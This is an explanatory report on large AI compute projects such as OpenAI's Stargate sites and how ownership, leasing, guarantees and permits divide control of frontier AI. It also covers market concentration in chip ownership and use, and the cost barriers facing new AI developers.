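# How large compute infrastructure projects affect who controls and can access frontier AI

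## What a large AI compute project is and who holds rights in it

A large AI compute project is a data centre, or a cluster of neighbouring ones, full of chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them through satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest can draw as much electricity as a city the size of San Diego. Some AI developers own their sites, including Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly rents, and in its projects a landlord, a chip owner, a power company, a guarantor and several public bodies hold different rights in a single site. Who controls frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and who can use it depend partly on who holds these rights.

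### What compute is and how to measure it

Compute is processing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the word only for the AI-specialised chips at a site, not the other computers on the campus. Developers need compute both to train models and to run them. In training, they run huge quantities of text and other data through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working on one job for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per request, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Much the same chips do both jobs, so whoever directs a site decides how much of it goes to training the next model and how much to serving users of the current one.

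People measure these sites in chips, watts or dollars, and the measures can rank the same two sites differently. The chip measure, the H100-equivalent, converts any AI chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing operations per second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) uses the highest 8-bit speed on each chip's specification sheet, but real jobs run slower than this peak. Power can mean IT power, which runs only the computers, or facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power. Companies and newspapers quote either figure, often without saying which.

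OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has more compute but less IT power than a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts (MW), while New Carlisle has about 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch projects that a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW) of capacity opening at the end of 2028 will provide more than twice the compute of a gigawatt at Abilene today.

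Dollar figures should be treated with the most caution. Epoch AI's capital costs for OpenAI's sites are all roughly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which suggests that its model applies a standard rate instead of using actual spending records. The figures are still useful for judging scale, as is the pace of growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months.

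### Stargate: one company, then many sites

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting immediately with $100 billion (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the company's finances and OpenAI for its operations. Microsoft, until then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, kept a right of first refusal (Nolan, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, 2025).

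The sites that followed did not share one owner. In September 2025 OpenAI named five more, three of them with Oracle and the others with SoftBank, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). By April 2026 OpenAI had stopped describing Stargate as a company. In OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) it is "OpenAI's long-term effort" to build compute, with financing and partnerships that "may evolve" so long as the capacity arrives. In practice Stargate has become a label for a set of separate deals. (Another campus with the name is in the United Arab Emirates.)

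The table shows the seven American sites that Epoch AI listed in April 2026, with later updates, and adds the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August. OpenAI is the user of all eight sites.

| Site | Developer or landlord | Owner of the chips | Planned power | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, on Lancium's campus | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | First building expected August 2027 |
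| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Land partly cleared by April 2026 |
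| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not announced | About 8 GW (IT power) | First 0.8 GW expected in 2028 |

Only Abilene is running. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW and $31.2 billion. The 618 MW figure is firmer, because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings and Epoch inferred one from the pace of construction. Epoch has been too early at this site before. Its *Changelog* records that in April it cut its figure for facility power from about 600 MW to 300 MW after a post by Oracle. Even at full size, Abilene is about an eighth of the planned capacity of the first seven sites.

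When companies announce gigawatts, they may be counting contracted capacity that is not yet operating. OpenAI wrote on 29 April 2026 that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States, where "securing" refers to contracts. A week earlier, Oracle had put the operating capacity at Abilene at 200 MW.

Several companies have different roles in OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists BorderPlex Digital and the investment firm Blue Owl as partners. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, at a cost of $66.3 billion. The Russian technology site iXBT puts the project's cost at $165 billion (Darth Sahara,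 2026, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*), so the two figures almost certainly cover different things.

OpenAI (2026) announced the biggest deal on 17 August 2026, a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data centre. Press reports of a 10-gigawatt campus, such as Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, use the figure for new power generation rather than the 8 GW that reaches the computers. In Georgia, by contrast, OpenAI is designing and developing the site itself and contracting directly with the utility, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*.

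### Who can decide or refuse what

The chip designer, which is Nvidia at most of these sites, decides which customers get scarce chips and when. In Ohio, Nvidia agreed to support the credit behind the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, and the campus will host only Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI has therefore given up its choice of chip supplier at its largest site. Nvidia depends on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its chips. A manufacturer can limit how many chips are made in a given year, but it has much less say over which data centres get them.

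A power supplier has no say over models, but it can determine when a site opens. At PORTS-Pike, the existing lines of AEP, the local utility, can largely carry the first 800 MW, but any further capacity requires new gas plants and a transmission line of about 50 miles. Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 6.8 GW of such plans across Stargate. This mostly replaces dependence on a power supplier with dependence on a fuel supplier. The New Mexico site is to run on fuel cells, which need natural gas. Problems with the gas supply could delay it by a year or two, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

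The site developer picks the tenant. In Abilene, Crusoe is putting up eight buildings on Lancium's campus and leasing them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a data centre directory. When OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there to 2.1 GW, Crusoe secured Microsoft as the tenant for the neighbouring 900 MW. A developer may also fail to deliver. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*, SB Energy had no data centre in operation when it filed to go public in 2026. It is now the landlord for 8 GW.

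The owner of the chips decides which to buy and when to replace them, bears the loss in value as they age, and still has them when the customer's contract ends. The cloud operator runs the machines day to day, maintains the servers, gives users access, and is physically able to cut a user off. At Abilene, Oracle is both the owner and the operator. Although it is physically able to cut off OpenAI's access, their contract determines whether it may do so and for what reasons.

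As tenant, OpenAI decides what the machines do. This right matters most for the direction of AI, and OpenAI has it while owning little. In return, it commits to long leases. In Milam County, an OpenAI affiliate holds 15-year "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*. In Ohio, rent starts only as each block of capacity becomes available, so SB Energy and its backers carry the risk of delay.

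Lenders can refuse to fund a phase, and they usually have a claim on the assets if the borrower defaults. At PORTS-Pike, they also have a guarantor, Nvidia. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, if OpenAI misses required lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, Nvidia generally covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and the proceeds of a new lease or sale, up to a total of $105 billion. OpenAI must then repay Nvidia. Nvidia may also take over the lease itself, help relet the capacity or arrange a sale. So if OpenAI failed, its chip supplier would have considerable influence over who ran 4.25 GW of compute. SiliconANGLE, citing SB Energy's prospectus, reported that Nvidia has an option to extend the guarantee to the remaining capacity, and that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines.

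Several levels of government can refuse a site. The PORTS-Pike transmission line and the first gas plant both need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. The state's environmental agency found one of the project's water-quality filings incomplete and asked for more information before continuing its review. The US Department of Energy owns part of the project's land. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the New Mexico project has faced protests and lawsuits. Texas, home to three of the sites, has put a moratorium on new data-centre approvals, though Industrial Info Resources expected it to have little effect on work already under way (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*). In August 2026 the Texas governor announced that OpenAI would follow the state's data-centre standards (San Angelo LIVE!, *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center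 Standards*, 2026). These powers cover land, water and electricity, and none of the permits gives a state a say in which models OpenAI trains.

Some parties also hold more than one role. In the filing that Renaissance Capital reproduces, SB Energy names SoftBank and OpenAI as both investors and customers, and Nvidia as both an investor and a guarantor. Counting separate companies would therefore overstate the number of independent vetoes.

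### Owning chips, using them, controlling models, having access

People arguing about who "has" compute tend to conflate four roles. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained at Abilene, is a convenient example because a different party fills nearly every one.

Oracle owns the chips, which gives it an asset, an income and perhaps another customer one day, but no claim on the model. OpenAI uses the chips and also controls the model. It decides whether to release GPT-5.5, in what form, to whom and at what price, and it would still do so if it moved the model to another company's machines. OpenAI has both use and control because it trained the model for itself. When a cloud customer rents chips to run a model that someone else trained, the customer uses the chips but doesn't control the model. A ChatGPT subscriber has access, which is the ability to use the model on OpenAI's terms.

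SB Energy's position shows that owning a compute site is separate from having access to the tenant's models. SB Energy owns the land and buildings at Milam County, but it gets OpenAI's models as a paying customer. When it signed the lease with OpenAI in January 2026, it also agreed to become a large customer, using OpenAI's programming interfaces and giving ChatGPT to its staff (OpenAI (2026)).

Outsiders can find out who owns compute much more easily than who uses it. Satellite images and permits reveal buildings and cooling equipment, but Epoch has warned, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that even with a perfect analysis of a site it may not know who uses the machines or how much. Figures on who owns compute are therefore better than figures on who directs it, but ownership figures can be badly misleading for a company like OpenAI.

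Access to AI models comes in degrees. A chat product such as ChatGPT gives users the least. The company chooses the model and the rules, and can change either overnight. A programming interface, or API, gives developers more flexibility by letting them build the model into their own software, but the model still runs on machines the provider controls, and the provider can close the account.

Downloadable weights give people more control over a model. Weights are the model's trained parameters, and people who have a copy can run the model on their own hardware, study it and alter it. The developer has no practical way to take the copy back. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with downloadable weights in the same week as the Stargate announcement, and claimed that it beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. Users of such a model still need hardware to run it, and they start from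 whatever the developer chose to train. Only those with enough chips to train a new model can decide what the next model will be. Owning the chips gives the most control, and renting them gives nearly as much for as long as the contract lasts.

Much of the early dispute over Stargate was between people concerned with who controls the compute and people concerned with who can use the resulting AI. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever* that Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, objected that funding on this scale concentrates power among the wealthiest and shuts out the public and independent researchers. OpenAI argues that more compute lets it offer better tools to more people at lower cost. These claims concern different rights, so evidence for one does little to refute the other. Alongside the Ohio lease,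 for example, OpenAI offered $100 of credit for Codex, its programming tool, to each of about 844,000 college students in the state. Students who take up the offer will have more access to frontier AI than before, but no say in how the 8 GW of compute in Pike County is used.

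## How concentrated AI compute is

Other companies own the chips that OpenAI uses at its Stargate sites, and this split between owners and users exists across the industry. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total, and only two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, belong to one of the five largest owners.

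### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the largest data-centre owners, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs itself, so it depends on Nvidia much less than its rivals do.

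The table compares what companies owned at the end of 2025 with what their frontier AI divisions used. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded and come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The usage figures are medians from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The percentages are shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

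| Company | Owned (million H100-equivalents) | Share of compute sold | Used for its own frontier AI (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 1.58 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | No estimate |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | No estimate |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | Almost none | – | 1.74 |
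| Anthropic | Almost none | – | 1.19 |

Ownership here includes chips still in boxes, while use covers only running chips. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. Epoch has no full breakdown of the remaining sixth or so, but thinks most of it belongs to neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The rest belongs to businesses that buy their own chips and to research organisations such as the US national laboratories.

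### How Epoch builds the ownership figures

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, and satellite images can't provide a full count. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, estimated that its site-by-site data covered 26% of world capacity in March 2026. Epoch therefore bases its ownership estimates on sales, using chip sellers' revenue and average prices to calculate how many chips they sold, then dividing the chips among buyers. It assigns chips designed by Google or Amazon to the company that designed them, and all of Huawei's chips to China.

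It is hard to estimate how many Nvidia chips each company buys, because Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue but doesn't say how much each one spends. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and then checks the result against the companies' reported capital spending. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output, chips would have been a shrinking part of its capital spending in 2025, when it was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

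Google's lead is well supported, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. The order below Microsoft is much less certain. Meta's range of 1.9 to 2.8 million includes the central figure for Amazon, and the only estimate of Oracle's 2024 purchases comes from one research firm.

Epoch leaves out of its count the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft make for themselves, though both make far fewer than Google or Amazon. It also excludes smuggled chips from its main count for China. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country in 2024 and 2025. Adding the upper figure would more than double China's share.

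Errors elsewhere also end up in the leftover category. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from that category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. An earlier Epoch post estimated that the five hyperscalers held about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Removing a million from a total of 21 million raises a 68% share to 71%, so the correction probably explains nearly all of the difference between the two estimates. Both show an increase of seven or eight points since early 2024, so the trend is more certain than the exact share.

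The trend toward concentration may not continue. In the quarter ending January 2026, customers outside the top five led Nvidia's growth, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue slipped. Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison because the data were not yet final.

### Who uses them

OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half. The table's figures for these five developers, from September 2026, total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The table covers only American developers because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) leaves the leading Chinese labs for later.

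The five estimates vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its cloud bills gives nearly the same number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its Anthropic estimate mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips, and Epoch calls its split for Meta "pretty rough".

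The percentages also depend on how long a chip takes to go from sale to operation. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's share is 11%. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share is 15%.

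With the same change, the five developers' combined share stays slightly below half. It would rise from 38% to 51% if Google and Meta kept the same number of working chips, but a longer delay leaves them with fewer. Using the low end of Epoch's range for the portion of Google's and Meta's chips in operation, the five developers have about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, or 47% of the 12 million. The shorter delay looks more likely for chips that have reached a cloud company, since CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

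Two of the largest uses of the other half or more are known, though Epoch doesn't attempt a full account. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. At Meta, roughly half goes to the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. Epoch's list of likely users also includes smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and work on images, biology and robotics.

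Frontier developers could in principle rent or take over much of this capacity, but they would have to outbid some very profitable uses. Meta's advertising business, for example, brings in more than $200 billion a year.

### How fast the developers' share can grow

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total about tripled in 2025. If a developer's compute multiplies by the same factor every year, and so does the world's, then:

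share after t years = starting share × (developer growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to two and a half years and about 80%.

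The two developers' compute can't keep quadrupling every year for long while the world total only triples, because their chips are part of that total. At the start, everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold a year. Once the two developers have 40% of the total, everyone else's can grow only 2.3-fold. At two-thirds, everyone else's stops growing, and at 75%, the developers' next quadrupling would take every AI chip in the world.

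A more realistic assumption is that everyone else's compute keeps growing 2.75-fold a year. The two developers would then have about 62% of the world's compute after five years instead of 84%, and the world total would have to be growing about 3.5-fold a year by that point. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It calculates that once the developers use most of the world's compute, continuing their fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year, even as the price of a given amount of compute falls.

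At more recent growth rates, the developers would reach the limit sooner. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). If the developers' compute grew fourfold a year, their share would double in about 1.6 years and reach the limit, now 65%, in under three. Fourfold growth is still plausible, because a dollar buys more compute each year and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) found that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling annually and OpenAI's was tripling.

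Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reports that he expects the industry to add 30 GW this year, 50 GW next year and 70 GW the year after. He expects the two companies to take half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would provide more compute than everything already installed.

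The mechanism is sound, because when the world total grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of all compute is less than a year old, and a large recent order can outweigh an early lead in chips. The date is more doubtful, because it depends on data centres opening on schedule, and only one of OpenAI's eight US Stargate sites is running.

### A concentration index

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is 10,000 when one company has everything and close to zero when there are thousands of small ones. Using the ownership shares in the table:

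25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,270

This figure leaves out China and the remaining owners. Including them would add at most about 100 points if China is treated as one owner and none of the others is larger than CoreWeave. Ownership is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with seven or eight equal owners. Under the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points.

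The ownership data don't show that AI compute passes a legal test for concentration, because they don't describe a market as competition law defines it, which is a set of products that a buyer could reasonably switch between. The data include chips that Meta used to select adverts and didn't offer to anyone, chips in China, and chips that OpenAI had already reserved for years ahead. A developer looking for 100,000 new chips next spring would have far fewer sellers to choose from than the index implies.

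The result also depends heavily on the stage of the supply chain being measured. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the total. Nvidia's share alone gives an index of more than 4,200 for chip suppliers, over three times the figure for owners. Assuming 16 million H100-equivalents were running, the five frontier developers' shares of use contribute only about 325 points to the index for users. Other users would add to this figure, but nobody has published their shares.

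### Whether ownership shares overstate control

AI developers control the compute they rent to train today's models. Epoch counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents appear under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, although OpenAI decides what runs on them. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind uses only about a tenth of what is running. Owners can't easily take rented capacity back, because contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis.

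SpaceX has rented chips to competitors of its own AI developer, SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch estimated that by mid-2026, before the Google deal began, SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

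Ownership matters more for new capacity, because the owner decides who gets it. Google, for example, decides how to divide its new chips among DeepMind, its search and advertising products, and outside customers such as Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these owners have financial interests in their customers that chip counts don't show.

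Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have some control over how customers reach the models. All three offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud platforms, and a developer may be unable to switch the chips behind such a service to its own research. Epoch estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million that year as their share of the revenue, equal to 8% of its sales.

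Some of the smaller owners also depend heavily on larger ones. One customer, which Epoch takes to be Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, so it directs more compute than the 17.5% it owns.

The developers limit this dependence by renting from several owners. Michael Parekh's newsletter post on Anthropic's draft share prospectus, *AI* (2026), lists computing commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, with up to $86 billion more for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. The largest item is more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google. Epoch reported in 2026 that Anthropic planned to buy TPUs outright. Any it buys will count as Anthropic's in the ownership data, even though Google designed them.

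## Why large compute needs keep developers out

A new developer would have to spend heavily before its first sale, and larger companies have already reserved the chips, memory and electricity it would need. It could still, in principle, reach the frontier by renting chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, which own almost none.

### Paying for a model before selling it

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, which makes it a fixed cost. The cost of running the model, by contrast, grows with the number of users. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, then:

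average cost per customer = F/q + c

*Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, concludes that the market tends toward a few large firms when the fixed cost F is very high and the marginal cost c is very low. Under those conditions, the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

In the invented example below, an incumbent and an entrant each spend $10 billion a year developing models. An imitator reaches nearly the same quality for $1 billion by copying what works.

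| | Incumbent | Entrant | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost per year | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Customers | 100 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Development cost per customer | $100 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Cost of serving one customer | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Average cost per customer | $200 | $2,100 | $300 |

Suppose everyone charges $250. The incumbent makes $5 billion, which it can use to cut its price to $200 or to train a larger model. The entrant loses $9.25 billion and needs about 67 million customers to break even. The imitator loses $250 million and needs fewer than 7 million customers, so its investors take a much smaller risk.

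The advantage of size shrinks as the cost of serving each customer rises. If that cost were $1,000, as it might be for people who leave coding agents running all day, the imitator's average cost would be 9% above the incumbent's instead of 50%.

The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. If 200 million customers each pay $150 a year more than they cost to serve, developers have $30 billion a year to spend on new models, enough for three companies at $10 billion each. If development costs then triple while the market doubles, the market can support only two.

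The leading developers can spread their costs over a lot of revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue above $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion, both extrapolated from recent sales. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of some sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share, as *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026) explains. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

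### What a frontier model costs

The most expensive known training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 cost in 2023, according to Epoch AI data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That is a doubling every year. Earlier studies found or expected faster growth. In 2024, economists cited a threefold yearly increase, and Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The chart may understate recent costs because it covers only models whose cost Epoch has estimated.

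All these figures are rough. To estimate the cost of a training run, researchers divide its total operations by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in most training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations on the type of Nvidia chip they use could cost $12 million to $56 million.

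The work before the final training run is a bigger obstacle than the run itself. Developers run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. They found the same pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 23% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute over a year, and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A developer that had to discover everything for itself could therefore pay four to ten times the cost of the final run.

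Research staff are also a large expense. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI put them at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, and energy at only 2% to 6%. A new developer may have to pay more than its rivals for the same people, since researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work.

Total compute spending has grown much faster than the cost of the largest training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You). In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, triple the 2025 figure (Epoch AI). These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a new developer must spend before its first sale.

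### Capacity that others have already booked

A new developer with enough money still has to get chips and somewhere to run them. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC or a contractor joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chips then need servers and a building with a grid connection, which can take years to get. A shortage at any of these stages limits how much compute comes online, even if there is plenty of everything else.

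New packaging lines and memory factories also take years to build, so large buyers book ahead. TSMC's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that packaging capacity would probably stay tight through 2025. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how this advantage builds on itself, as compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure.

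Suppliers can use the leading developers' large orders to secure loans and build capacity, whereas a start-up with 18 months of funding can offer them little in return for reserving capacity. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed plans to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW of capacity in 2027, over five times what it had at the end of 2025.

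When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. This keeps chips from sitting unused, but it favours companies that already have buildings and power. Small developers can avoid this problem by renting chips from a neocloud. Nvidia has good reason to supply neoclouds, since its largest customers are designing their own chips.

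Most chip contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how much longer small buyers wait, but there is better evidence on price. Cloud companies publicly list lower hourly rates for customers who commit for one to three years, so a start-up that can't commit pays more for the same machine. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was aggressive buying of capacity by OpenAI and Anthropic. Newcomers pay such an increase immediately, while customers with long fixed-price contracts avoid it until their contracts end.

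Large buyers don't always pay less. Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying SpaceX a large premium for chips at the Colossus sites. The deal costs $15 billion a year. If all of that were for Colossus 1, the rate would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly two to four times the rates that Denain and Wu assume for MiniMax and Z.ai. The true rate is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2. Anthropic seems to have paid more to get a very large block of chips quickly, which few start-ups could afford to do.

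Reserving compute is also a risk for developers. Some of Anthropic's contracts are long and hard to cancel, and 吕 warns that such commitments could become a financial burden rather than a barrier to competitors if model prices fall or demand slows. Developers in trouble might then sublet their capacity cheaply to entrants.

### When high costs become market power

A market with few companies doesn't necessarily have high prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Whether those firms can overcharge depends on what their customers could switch to.

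Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that customers in late 2024 could choose among 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. The leading models were so similar that users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

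Such low prices are good for customers, but they can't last if developers are to recover their fixed costs. In the invented example, no company could pay for its models at a price of $100. Some would give up or merge, and the survivors could raise prices. Korinek and Vipra think rising fixed costs helped cause three deals in 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the staff or technology of the smaller developers Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, respectively. They don't predict a monopoly, because the market may grow as fast as the cost of competing in it.

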